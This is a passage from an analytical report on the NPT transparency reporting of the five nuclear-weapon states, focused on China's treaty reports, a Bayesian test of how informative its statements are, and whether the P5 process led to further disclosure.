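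In 2015 the initiative called for the five to report regularly, ideally every year. In 2017 it replaced its disarmament form with a template for all parties to the treaty. The new template covered the whole 2010 Action Plan, which brought it closer to the broad coverage of the five's framework. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that press for faster disarmament, called the five's reports "inconsistent and patchy" and asked for baselines and benchmarks, so that readers could measure each new report against a starting point and targets.

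Governments without nuclear weapons have made little use of the template. By Hartwell's count, they submitted 37 national reports to the 2022 Review Conference, and only five of these followed the initiative's template or a close variant, although ten states had sponsored the original form. The five nuclear-weapon states could fairly point this out, but a field left blank by Russia conceals much more than one left blank by Austria.

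Whether the five have agreed on a standard reporting form, as Action 21 encouraged, is still disputed. The British government treats their common framework as that form. According to a working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the five reported in 2014 and 2015 but had "yet to agree" on one. The working paper is right if a standard form means a template with boxes to fill in.

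### What the other four states disclose

China's reports are sparse, but judging them against the initiative's form would be misleading, because none of the five states has adopted it. It is fairer to compare them with what the other four disclose. In the table below, the 2014 rows show what each government had made public by about the time of its first report, and the 2022 rows rely mainly on Hartwell's comparison of the five reports submitted to that year's conference.

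| State and year | Warheads, total and deployed | Delivery systems | Fissile material | Dismantlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2014 | 4,804 in total; deployed strategic warheads published under New START | Totals published under New START | Stocks and surplus, in figures | Running total |
| United States, 2022 | 3,750 in total; treaty ceiling for deployed | Modernisation described briefly | Stocks and surplus, in figures | Running total |
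| United Kingdom, 2014 | No more than 225, to fall to 180; fewer than 160 operationally available | Four submarines | Halt in production | Planned cuts; no running total |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Upper limit of 260; nothing on deployed | Some detail on renewal | Halt in production; no quantities | Past cuts mentioned; no quantities |
| France, 2014 | Fewer than 300, all deployed | Four submarines; aircraft and missile types named | Dates production ended; no quantities | All retired weapons; no count |
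| France, 2022 | Upper limit | Modernisation mentioned briefly | Halt in production; plants dismantled | Past cuts; few figures |
| Russia, 2014 | No total; deployed strategic warheads published under New START | Totals published under New START | Warhead uranium diluted under a 1993 deal with the United States | Cuts under treaties |
| Russia, 2022 | No total; treaty ceilings | Emphasis on non-nuclear modernisation | Halt in production; past dilution of uranium | Indirect, through past treaties |
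| China, 2022 | No figures | Modernisation acknowledged; no details | Past scaling back of production; no quantities | Not addressed |

China disclosed the least in 2022, but the other four states did not all meet a higher common standard. Only the United States gave a count of its warheads. Britain and France gave upper limits, which are less informative because a state with 200 warheads can truthfully report a limit of 260. Russia gave no total of its own. Most official public information about Russia's deployed weapons came from New START, under which Russia and the United States exchanged data and allowed inspections. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the public lost that source, and the reporting framework did not require Russia to replace it.

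Disclosure has also declined. In 2010 the British government revealed that it had fewer than 160 operationally available warheads and no more than 225 altogether, and announced that it would reduce the total to 180. Its Integrated Review of March 2021 raised the limit to 260. The government kept reporting under the same headings but stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile, deployed warheads and deployed missiles, arguing that ambiguity complicates an aggressor's calculations.

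How much the United States discloses about its stockpile has depended on who is president. In 2010 the Obama administration declassified the stockpile total, which was 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, and earlier totals back to 1962. The first Trump administration stopped releasing new totals in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed in 2021. At the 2026 Review Conference the United States described its stockpile transparency as running to "as recently as September 2023", more than two years earlier. France may also become less open, because its president announced a change of policy in March 2026, and the upper limit in its 2022 report could be the last it publishes.

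Hartwell and Spilman describe unilateral disclosures as discretionary, reversible and often impossible to verify. The record since 2014 supports the first two points, as much for the democracies as for other states, though China had no published figures to withdraw.

### How outside monitors judged the five

Several nongovernmental groups tracked whether the parties were carrying out the 2010 Action Plan. They mostly scored progress on the plan's actions, using the reports as evidence, so their scores are not ratings of any one state's report.

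In *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions*, a monitoring report for the James Martin Center, Mukhatzhanova (2014) turned each action in the Action Plan into one or more statements that could be true or false. One, for example, was that states declare to the IAEA the fissile material they no longer need for military purposes. Depending on the statement, she answered yes or no, or judged progress to be significant, limited or absent. She used a separate category for states that had completed an action before 2010, and red flags for worrying trends such as the modernisation of arsenals. She decided against numerical scores because the Action Plan contains hardly any targets or deadlines to score against.

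Writing just before the five states submitted their first reports, Mukhatzhanova accepted that they had adopted a standard reporting form. But she expected the reports to vary a great deal because the five still held different views on transparency. She also found that the states that had not previously published arsenal or dismantlement figures had not changed their policies since 2010.

*The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) graded each action red for no concrete progress, yellow for some effort but not enough, or green if states were making progress and carrying it out. Of the 22 actions on disarmament, eleven were red, six yellow and five green, while eleven of the 18 on nuclear energy were green. Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson work for Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and they judge the five states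 severely. From the 2014 reports, they concluded that the five had held only limited discussions on transparency and had concentrated on the glossary, which the Action Plan had not called for.

The two monitors differ partly because they used different criteria. Mukhatzhanova could credit the five states for adopting a reporting form, even though she had doubts about what they would put in it. Gandenberger and colleagues were looking for concrete progress towards disarmament, which adopting a form does not in itself provide.

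Hiroshima for Peace publishes a third kind of assessment, a table summarising how transparent each nuclear-armed state is. Its researchers organise the table using the initiative's draft form, which the five states would not fill in. The form has fields for warheads, delivery vehicles, fissile material and strategy. The table has an advantage over scoring actions, because readers can see which subject a government has left out.

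### Reporting at the 2022 and 2026 conferences

No Review Conference since 2010 has settled what the reports should contain. The 2015 draft final document, as reprinted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2016), noted the agreement on a common framework and the five states' reports of 2014 and 2015, but the conference did not adopt the draft.

In 2022 the parties agreed to create a working group on improving the review process, including its transparency and accountability. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative brought its reporting proposals to that group. By then many governments wanted each of the five states not only to improve its report but also to present it in person and answer questions on it.

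Hartwell found that states without nuclear weapons had converged on two reports from each of the five nuclear-weapon states per review cycle, but not on when the reports should be submitted. They also disagreed over who else should report in detail. At the 2025 Preparatory Committee, some wanted extra reporting from countries that host an ally's nuclear weapons or rely on them for protection. The United States led the resistance, arguing that this would create a third category of party, between the nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. The objection has some basis in the treaty, which recognises only two categories, but it also suited Washington, whose allies would have had to do the extra reporting.

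With the negotiations stalled, individual states found their own ways to link their reports to the commitments in the Action Plan. At a side event in 2025, the French delegation handed out an aide-mémoire that matched each commitment to the relevant part of France's report and briefly described what France had done. Britain had already cited about two dozen commitments in its 2022 report, and in 2026 it added an annex modelled on the French document. These references help readers find relevant information, and because they disclose nothing new, governments can produce them easily.

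The United States held a voluntary side event to discuss its report during the 2026 conference. Russia's 48-page report shows that a long report can comply with the framework and still be mostly a list of grievances. It listed 19 factors that Moscow considered harmful to its security, including NATO's expansion, to explain why it was not ready for further cuts. The Russian newspaper Kommersant made the 19 reasons its headline in *И пусть безъядерный мир подождет* (2026) ("And let the nuclear-free world wait").

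### For and against a loose form

The advantage of loose headings is that all five states could accept them. Hartwell calls flexibility their core political requirement and credits it for the framework's durability. All five reported in 2014 and 2015 and again in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. They probably would not have done so if the form had included headings for the number and status of their warheads. Russia and China were not publishing totals in 2014, so both would have had to change national policy before the first report.

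Hartwell and Spilman point out that some of the secrecy has a military purpose, because nuclear deterrence depends on forces surviving an attack and uncertainty about where weapons are deployed can protect them. This is a better argument for hiding the weapons' locations than for hiding how many there are. A technologically weaker state may also want to keep an adversary unsure how advanced its weapons are.

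But readers cannot compare reports that use different measures, or none. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative called a standard form "an important first step" because it would give everyone a common frame of reference. The five have had shared headings since 2013 but have not agreed on anything more detailed, and Hartwell sees little prospect that they will while the P5 process is stagnant.

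The framework's headings only name a subject, so in 2022 British officials could drop the number of deployed warheads they had once given and write about something else. If there had been a field marked "deployed warheads", they would have had to leave it blank. Probably neither the framework nor a stricter form could have prevented the decision, but the form would have made it obvious to any diplomat who compared the two reports.

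## What China's treaty reports disclose and withhold

China reported to the treaty's other members long before the five nuclear-weapon states agreed on common headings. China's *National Report on the Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2000) covers non-proliferation, disarmament and civilian nuclear energy in six pages. A separate report, *Steps to advance the Middle East peace process* (2010), followed a provision that the parties had adopted at their 2000 conference.

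The reports under the common framework are longer. China's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* was 20 pages long in 2014 and 23 in 2021. China also reported to the Preparatory Committee in 2019, according to UNODA's *Official Documents*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the latest report, which has the same title, online in 2026, six days before the Review Conference opened. Wang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, noted that it was the first such report since 2021.

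| Date | Submitted for | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2000 | Review Conference | NPT/CONF.2000/22 |
| 4 May 2010 | Review Conference (Middle East only) | NPT/CONF.2010/32 |
| 29 April 2014 | Preparatory Committee | NPT/CONF.2015/PC.III/13 |
| 2019 | Preparatory Committee | On the UN disarmament office's list |
| 16 November 2021 | Review Conference, held in 2022 | NPT/CONF.2020/41 |
| 21 April 2026 | Review Conference | On the foreign ministry's website |

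It is unclear whether China submitted a national report in 2015. The draft final document of that year's review conference refers to reports from all five states in 2014 and 2015. However, Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2015 NPT Review Conference*, an incomplete list, includes only one document from China, the diplomatic note with which it submitted the glossary.

### What China repeated, added and dropped

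China wrote its 2000 report before the framework existed and its 2026 report under it, so comparing them gives some idea of what the framework added. The comparison cannot isolate the framework's effect, because China's arsenal and its relations with the United States also changed a great deal in between.

China's 2026 report follows the framework's order and covers disarmament first, whereas its 2000 report began with non-proliferation. Of the 97 numbered paragraphs in the 2026 report, three are introductory, 35 cover disarmament, 35 cover non-proliferation and 24 cover peaceful uses.

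| Subject | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No first use | Unconditional pledge; 1994 draft treaty | Same pledge and draft treaty; a 2024 working paper |
| Size of arsenal | "Smallest nuclear arsenal" | "Minimum level required for national security" |
| Nuclear tests | 45, from 1964 to 1996 | Fewest among the five; no number |
| Joining disarmament talks | Four conditions | "When conditions are ripe" |
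| Test ban treaty | Sent to the legislature for ratification | Preparations to implement it at home |
| Command and alert | Not covered | One paragraph |
| Transparency | No section | Ten paragraphs |
| Civilian facilities offered for safeguards | No count | 30 |

Much of the disarmament part is the same in both reports. China again cited its 1994 agreement with Russia and its 1998 agreement with the United States not to target each other, as well as the closure of its weapons research site in Qinghai. It still opposed missile defences and expected the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first.

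China no longer claims in its treaty reports to have the smallest arsenal, and that claim would be hard to defend now. SIPRI estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, well above the limits that Britain and France have reported.

China has also become vaguer about when it would join multilateral disarmament. In 2000 it listed four conditions. The United States and Russia had to cut their arsenals to a level comparable with those of the other nuclear states and destroy the weapons they cut. States had to halt work on space weapons and destabilising missile defences, and every nuclear state had to renounce first use. These conditions were demanding, but diplomats could have checked whether other states had met them. The first has become easier to meet as China's arsenal has grown. In 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still called for large American and Russian cuts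 but set no level.

China's 2026 report also does not mention ratifying the test ban treaty, though it reports "significant progress" in preparing to implement the treaty and supports its early entry into force. In 2000, China reported that the treaty was before the Standing Committee of its legislature. The civilian part of the older report names five countries that had bought Chinese research reactors, including Iran and Syria, but the newer one has no such list.

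Some of the added length is complaints about other governments. China objected to the American "Golden Dome" missile defence programme, the US and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, a Japanese official's remark that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and Japan's release of water from the Fukushima plant.

The framework's clearest contribution is probably the heading on transparency, a subject China did not discuss in 2000. Under the framework, China has to write something there or leave a conspicuous gap. In 2026 it used much of the space to explain why it does not publish figures, which at least gives other governments a stated reason to dispute. The framework seems to have done little for transparency about capabilities, since China published its number of nuclear tests before the headings existed and had dropped the figure by 2026.

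### The disarmament part of the 2026 report

China is clearest about when it would use nuclear weapons. It pledges never to use them first and never to use or threaten to use them against states or zones without nuclear weapons. It also says that it has never deployed them in other countries and does not promise to defend allies with them (a "nuclear umbrella").

According to the paragraph on command and alert, the Central Military Commission, which heads China's armed forces, controls the nuclear forces. In normal circumstances the forces keep "a moderate level of alert". If China comes under nuclear threat, the commission orders a higher level to prepare for a counterstrike, and the forces strike back if China suffers a nuclear attack.

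A foreign officer can learn from this who gives the orders and in what sequence things should happen, but not what "moderate" means. The word could describe a force whose warheads are stored away from the missiles, as China has traditionally kept most of its own, or one with some missiles loaded and crews on duty. The P5 Glossary does not resolve the ambiguity, because it does not define a deployed warhead.

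It is also unclear whether China would wait for an enemy's warheads to land before it fired. The ministry lists early warning and rapid response among five capabilities that China is improving. A state would need both to launch while an attack was still on its way, but early warning also helps it move missiles out of danger. China's 2015 defence white paper, which SIPRI quotes, listed the same five improvements in the same order and almost the same words, so the list does not show how much China improved in the eleven years between the two documents.

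The most specific information about weapons comes from a military parade. China listed five strategic missiles that it had displayed in Beijing on 3 September 2025:

- the JingLei-1, a long-range missile launched from aircraft;
- the JuLang-3, an intercontinental missile launched from submarines;
- the DongFeng-61, a land-based intercontinental missile;
- a new type of DongFeng-31, also land-based and intercontinental;
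- the DongFeng-5C, a liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile.

The report describes this display as the first showing of China's land, sea and air forces as a nuclear triad, which officially confirms that China has nuclear missiles for all three. It does not give the number of missiles, how many warheads each can carry, or how many are in service.

China also reported that in late March 2026 it took representatives of nearly 20 countries, including disarmament ambassadors, to the 816 nuclear plant in Chongqing. Work on the plant had stopped when it was 85 per cent complete, and China presented this as proof of its restraint. The visitors could confirm that China had abandoned this plant, but not what other plants produce today.

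A missile test in September 2024 is a better example of openness that others can check. China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific and reported that it had notified the United States, Russia and other countries beforehand, and those governments know whether it did. China and Russia have had an agreement to notify each other of launches since 2009, and in 2020 they extended it for another ten years.

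China's treaty reports did not give the number of its warheads or launchers, an upper limit for either, or how much plutonium and enriched uranium it holds for weapons. China affirmed a moratorium on nuclear tests but did not mention one on producing material for weapons. SIPRI had noted a decade earlier that China had never officially declared such a moratorium. China does support a treaty to ban production, if governments negotiate it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

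### Exact figures for civilian work

The civilian part gives detailed figures. At the end of 2025 China had 59 nuclear power units in operation, with a capacity of 62.48 million kilowatts. It had offered 30 facilities for IAEA safeguards, including reactors, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line. Its €14.04 million contribution to the agency's technical cooperation fund that year made up 14.675 per cent of the total. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also reported that the country irradiates 1.73 million tonnes of farm products and food a year.

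The passages on the test ban are nearly as precise. China agreed to build 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory for detecting radioactive particles and gases. It reported that only the Beijing station was incomplete, because officials were still choosing a site. It named the stations that the test ban treaty organisation had certified and gave the month of the latest certification, at Kunming.

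So Chinese officials can compile a detailed report. Outside bodies already know about many of the things these figures cover. The IAEA has the list of facilities and receives the contributions, and the test ban organisation certifies the stations. China reveals little by repeating such figures, and a false one would be easy to catch. No outside body keeps a record of China's warheads, so publishing their number would reveal new information.

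### China's case for explaining policy first

China denies that it is secretive. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, claimed "maximum transparency with respect to its nuclear strategy", according to the state-run Global Times' *Envoy says China opposes nuclear proliferation in whatever forms* (2019). The 2026 report makes a broader claim, that China practises maximum nuclear transparency as far as its security allows.

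In China's view, the purpose of transparency is to build trust and prevent nuclear war. Other governments most need to know when a state would use its nuclear weapons, it argues, and a state that has renounced first use has told them. If all five states did the same, they would remove one way a nuclear war could start, whatever the size of their arsenals. China therefore calls no first use "the most practical measure of transparency".

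China also argues that the five states should not all have to disclose the same things, because their forces differ greatly in size and they face different threats. In a May 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected a standard reporting template, saying it would reinforce the strategic advantages of some states and harm the security of others. After the Americans mentioned publishing their stockpile figures, the Chinese side replied, "China doesn't have over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display", and declined to be compared.

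Disclosing the size of an arsenal can hurt the weaker side. Suppose a state has 150 missiles, and an enemy believes it could destroy 140 of them in a surprise attack. If the enemy knows the total, it expects at most ten missiles in return and may hope that its missile defences can stop them. If it knows only that the total is between 150 and 300, it has to allow for as many as 160 surviving missiles, which makes an attack much less attractive.

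The argument for keeping the number secret gets weaker as the arsenal grows. A state with 300 missiles could deter an attack better by publishing the number than by letting an enemy hope it had only 150. China's arsenal is now larger than those of Britain and France, both of which have published upper limits. A Chinese official could fairly answer that China compares itself with the United States, which has many more warheads and is building missile defences. But that does not explain why publishing a rough upper limit would be so dangerous.

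China also warns that sensitive information could help other states or groups acquire nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to keep warhead designs and storage site security secret, but it hardly applies to the total number of warheads.

China therefore concludes that openness should be voluntary and increase step by step, as each state's situation allows. It also objects to making transparency the main focus of treaty meetings. Some governments treat transparency as an interim measure on the way to disarmament. In another statement from May 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted that states could discuss it as such but insisted that it must not weaken or replace the goal of disarmament. The concern has some merit, because a government could disclose its stockpile every year without ever reducing it.

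China accepts the reports, and in 2025 it proposed that the P5 voluntarily negotiate how often to submit them. But it has resisted proposals for regular interactive discussions of national reports, according to a briefing from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026). China and Russia have also backed the demand, opposed by the United States, for extra reports from countries in "nuclear alliances".

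### The reply, and Chinese answers to it

Critics reply that no first use is only a statement of intentions, which outsiders cannot check. Weitz (2015), discussing a Pentagon report on China's forces, pointed out that some Chinese officers had publicly suggested that China should consider using nuclear weapons first if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear force or its government. China also based nuclear and conventional missiles and their command systems together. An American strike on conventional missiles could therefore destroy nuclear ones, and Chinese commanders would have to decide whether its no-first-use pledge still held.

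The other complaint is that expanding an arsenal without publishing its size encourages rivals to plan for the worst. Suppose an American planner thinks that China may have 600 or 1,500 warheads. New submarines take many years to build, and the planner would rather have too many weapons than too few, so she prepares for 1,500. If the real figure is 600, China's secrecy has helped to justify an American build-up that China will feel it has to answer. Governments without nuclear weapons want figures because they consider transparency indispensable for nuclear disarmament, as they said in a 2025 working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

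In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang argues that certain nuclear-weapon states use doubts about no first use as a pretext for refusing to discuss it. That may well be true of some governments, but the pledge is hard to check whatever its critics' motives.

Jiang's other answer, a treaty on mutual no first use, is better. He expects it to push the nuclear-weapon states to adjust their postures and force structures, which would matter for the argument because outsiders can sometimes observe how a state bases and arms its missiles. China wants such a treaty, and Jiang reports that its disarmament ambassador is willing to discuss the difficulties, including definitions and verification. So far, though, China has not proposed a particular inspection. In its 2026 report it also opposed developing verification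 measures apart from specific treaties, so verification would have to wait for the treaty.

Jiang gives China's official explanation for the growth of its arsenal. China says other nuclear-weapon states have eroded its confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, and that modernisation is meant to restore that confidence. Jiang also wants all five nuclear-weapon states to explain which parts of their modernisation they need and which are overreactions to misjudged threats.

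This is a reasonable account of why China might build more weapons, but a weaker argument for hiding how many it has. A retaliatory force deters an enemy only if the enemy believes that enough of it would survive, which is presumably one reason China parades missiles through Beijing. It is also hard to see how China could persuade the other P5 states that its build-up is no larger than it needs without giving some idea of its size.

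Chinese officials have mostly answered by criticising the United States. According to Global Times (2026), the Chinese delegation at the 2026 conference rejected the "China nuclear threat" as a false narrative and accused Washington of abandoning arms control treaties and spending nearly $100 billion a year on nuclear forces. These charges are relevant to who is driving the arms race, but not to whether a Chinese figure would calm American planners.

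### An information test

When China published its 2026 report, a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that the country's nuclear commitments had brought "stability and certainty" to the world, according to China Daily. A reader can work out how much certainty a sentence provides by taking two possibilities and comparing how likely China would be to publish the sentence if each were true.

Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that China has 600 or 1,500 warheads. All the numbers in this test are invented. The reader's odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on new evidence, gives the new odds:

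odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that China would publish the sentence if it had 600 warheads, divided by the chance that it would do so if it had 1,500. If the chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing about the size of the arsenal.

Suppose a reader thinks China has either 600 or 1,500 warheads, with equal probability, and China then announces that it has no more than 700. The reader might put the chance of this announcement at 50 per cent if China has 600, but at 5 per cent if it has 1,500, because satellite images or defectors might expose the lie. The announcement is then 10 times as likely under the lower number, so the odds move from even to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent that China has 600.

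The test gives the following results for four statements in the 2026 report.

| Statement | Chance if 600 | Chance if 1,500 | Ratio | Odds of 600 to 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces are at the minimum level required for national security | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Forces keep a moderate level of alert in normal circumstances | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| China showed five named missiles for use from land, sea and air | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 3 to 4 |
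| China has offered 30 civilian facilities for safeguards | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 1 |

China decides what "the minimum level" of nuclear capability for its security is, and says it continually reassesses the threats it faces. It could therefore call 600 warheads the minimum, or 1,500. In May 2010 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was already promising to keep the country's nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security". Because China has used the same words in such different years, readers have no reason to connect them with any particular number.

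*The level of alert.* China's description of its alert level as "moderate" does not help a reader estimate its number of warheads, because readiness and size are separate matters. It does give some evidence about whether China keeps most of its missiles ready to fire within minutes. A government that did so would probably be less willing to call its alert level "moderate", so the likelihood ratio would not be exactly 1. How far it moved from 1 would depend on how loosely the reader thought China was using the word.

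A state with 1,500 warheads would probably have more kinds of missile to show, so China's April 2026 statement about its missiles slightly raises the probability of the larger arsenal, to about 57 per cent. This applies only to someone who had not heard about the September 2025 parade. An American analyst who had watched the parade had already made the adjustment, so for her the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

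The figure of 30 civilian facilities offered to the IAEA is exact and easy to check, but China could offer that many whether its arsenal was large or small. A report can contain many such numbers without changing a reader's estimate of the arsenal.

The test also explains the complaint about no first use. China might keep or break its pledge in a desperate war, but it would publish the same sentence in peacetime either way, so the ratio is about 1. An action that would make a first strike harder would be better evidence. For example, if inspectors found warheads stored far from their missiles, that would be evidence against plans for a sudden first strike, because a state with such plans would be less likely to accept the delay in launching.

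Omissions can also be informative. Suppose a reader in 2026 is unsure whether China has 200 warheads or 600, and notices that the old claim to the "smallest nuclear arsenal" is missing. With 200 warheads, China could probably still make the claim and would have little reason to drop it, so the reader puts the chance of omission at 20 per cent. With 600, the claim would be false, and a truthful government would certainly omit it. The omission therefore multiplies the odds of 600 against 200 by five. It does not help a reader choosing between 600 and 1,500, since the claim would be false in both cases.

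These results depend on how much the reader trusts China. A suspicious planner might put the chance that China would announce a limit of 700 at 50 per cent if it had 600 warheads and 40 per cent if it had 1,500. The ratio of these chances would then be 1.25 instead of 10, and the announcement would raise the probability of 600 warheads only from 50 to about 56 per cent. The inspections under New START reduced this problem because they made a false declaration riskier and a true one more convincing.

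## What followed from the glossary and the reports

The case for the glossary and the shared reports was that small steps lead to larger ones; nobody claimed that a glossary would itself reduce arsenals. In 2016 the five states called the two instruments "a sound foundation for further cooperative work" in a joint statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Ten years later, there is a fair amount of evidence about what they built on that foundation.

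### Stepping stone or substitute

A small step could lead to a larger one in several ways. Officials who spend years on a minor project learn the subject and get to know their counterparts, so they could negotiate a treaty if their leaders ever wanted one. The French analyst Emmanuelle Maitre makes this case for the Young Professionals Network, a group of academics from the five states set up in 2021, in a collection by Dall’Arche, Doyle and colleagues (2026), *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. Talking can also clear up misreadings, which makes rivals less inclined to plan for the worst. A modest instrument sets a precedent, and adding a line to an existing report is easier than creating one. Finally, a government that reports regularly invites comparison with others and may be embarrassed by what it leaves out.

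The rival account is that the small step replaces the larger one. A government under pressure to negotiate can point to its meetings and publications, and the pressure eases. Christopher Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, warned of this in a 2019 speech, *The P5, the “N5,” and the NPT Review Conference*. He was glad that the five were meeting, but said that "meetings per se are just that: meetings". He did not want Russia and China to use them as "cover" for avoiding direct talks with the United States.

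| Mechanism | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained officials and contacts | Talks survive bad relations and move on to harder subjects | Talks stop, or repeat themselves |
| Fewer misreadings | Governments can name a misunderstanding that they cleared up | Nobody can give an example |
| Precedent | Each report or edition covers something more demanding | New editions, but no new obligations |
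| Reputation | The gaps in the reports shrink | Governments publish less without much cost |
| Substitution | Governments cite the small step when refusing a larger one, and demands for the larger one fade | Demands continue or grow |

Both accounts predict more meetings and a second glossary, so neither development shows which is right. It is more useful to ask whether the meetings became more demanding and whether anyone used them as an excuse.

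### The doctrine talks

The talks on nuclear doctrine are the best evidence that the P5 process grew. A state's doctrine is its official account of what its nuclear weapons are for and when it would use them. The five had discussed doctrine since their first conference, but only as one item among many. In October 2019 Britain convened a separate meeting about it in New York. According to Hoell and Persbo, the five sent one another their doctrines in advance, gave short statements and asked questions. In February 2020 the five decided to make these talks permanent.

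Officials from all five states told Hoell and Persbo that the talks had "immense value". One described hearing an answer and thinking, "Ah, that's what you meant!" One would expect such moments if talking reduces misreadings. But when outsiders at the 2020 London conference asked for an example, the five declined to give one, probably to avoid embarrassing each other. Hoell and Persbo suggested that the five states submit three examples in writing to the next Review Conference. Their joint communiqué of December 2021 and their leaders' statement a month later contain none.

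Many points needed clarifying. In an interview for the same study, a Chinese participant insisted that China "has no launch-on-warning posture", meaning that it does not plan to fire while an enemy's missiles are still in the air. Six years later, China's treaty report listed early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China was improving. The other four P5 states would benefit greatly from hearing how those two statements fit together. A Chinese official may have told them, but governments outside the P5 process have no way to know.

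The talks survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Thomas Countryman, a former American assistant secretary of state, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025) that senior contacts all but stopped. Officials two levels lower still met, though less often, and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. The best evidence that these meetings were worth having is that for three years they were the only meaningful contacts between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts, and some participants found them more substantive than the senior meetings.

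Russia convened working-level meetings in Riyadh and Geneva in 2024, and China convened one in Dubai that December. China's press release said the participants had a "candid discussion" of doctrines and agreed that it was timely, but did not say what anyone explained. At the two meetings under Britain's chairmanship, the most recent in December 2025, the five discussed doctrine, perceptions of risk and practical steps to reduce risk.

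Sahil Shah, who wrote the British chapter for Dall’Arche and colleagues, found in April 2026 that the doctrine exchanges had remained "largely static", with the five mostly giving formal presentations. He proposed that each state describe how it interprets another's doctrine and the forces behind it, so that the other could correct any mistakes. The five had apparently not tried this simple exercise in more than six years of talks. He also wanted them to commit to translating updates to their main doctrinal documents into each other's languages, which should have been an easy next step after two glossaries in four languages.

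Shah found that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted agreeing to new risk reduction measures, but that both had recently become willing to discuss specific kinds. So the contacts lasted, and the agenda may have become slightly more practical.

### The leaders' statement of January 2022

The P5 process is best known for the statement the five leaders issued on 3 January 2022. Its central sentence, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, came from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Countryman, the statement came out of a meeting of senior officials in December 2021, and each of the five states insisted on additions that diluted the original. They added, for instance, that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", which each state could say of its own arsenal.

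Governments without nuclear weapons welcomed the sentence and asked what would come of it. The New Agenda Coalition called it "an important signal" that the five now had to turn into action, and complained that they were modernising their arsenals at the same time. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after the statement, and its nuclear threats soon made people doubt the promises the five had made to states without nuclear weapons.

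The link between the statement and the glossary is weak. The leaders reaffirmed that they did not target their weapons at one another or at any other state, and the glossary's second edition, submitted three days earlier, defines "de-target". But the leaders were repeating pledges made before the working group defined the term.

The statement itself also has better explanations. The Review Conference had been due to open the next day, and the five wanted something to bring to it. The American and Russian presidents had endorsed the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence at their Geneva summit in June 2021, and China and Russia endorsed it together later that month. The P5 process was useful as a place for officials to draft a joint version, but three of the five had accepted the main sentence before drafting began.

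### What did not follow

China still publishes no warhead figures, not even an upper limit. The five states have no agreed rules for counting weapons and have not inspected one another's warheads through the P5 process. In 2020, by Hoell and Persbo's account, outside estimates of China's arsenal usually ranged from 240 to 300 warheads. Some Russian experts were already guessing far higher numbers, one of them 1,600 to 1,800. SIPRI's estimate for January 2025 was at least 600.

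Chinese secrecy only partly explains why the glossary and reports did not lead to much more disclosure. All five states worked on the same glossary and reported under the same headings, but none now discloses substantially more about its warheads than it did in 2014, and Britain discloses less. If regular reports created strong pressure to fill the gaps, one would expect disclosure to increase first in democracies with active parliaments and newspapers.

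The 2026 Review Conference provides some evidence for substitution. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the five "methodically forced the removal" of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. Chatham House found the five badly divided at the conference, but they agreed on removing these passages. The final draft instead called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue", which could help future discussions of arms control. The conference failed to adopt the draft.

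### Has the process become an excuse?

King's College London's *The P5 Process* (2020), written with the European Leadership Network after a series of workshops, recorded a concern that some of the five states might use the process as an excuse to avoid bilateral talks. It did not name those states, but Countryman writes in his chapter for Dall'Arche and colleagues that China continues to claim that taking part in the P5 process is an adequate substitute for discussing security directly with the United States.

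He also cites an example from Washington. On 25 March 2026, members of Congress pressed Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, on whether he had sought direct talks with Russia or China. DiNanno answered only that the United States planned to engage through the P5 process. About six years earlier, Ford had warned Moscow and Beijing against this excuse on behalf of the first Trump administration.

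Governments do cite the P5 process when asked to do more, but it is much less clear that they would have done more without it. China and the United States held a round of arms control talks in November 2023, while the process was running. China suspended those talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan rather than the P5 process.

Other governments also kept up their demands, which the glossary did not satisfy. In 2016, the year after the first glossary came out, the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. One critic told Hoell and Persbo that the glossary work was "adding insult to injury" at a time when the five were questioning their existing commitments. An official from the New Agenda Coalition told them that the five "simply haven't done enough". In 2026, Ireland was still asking for reports that others could compare.

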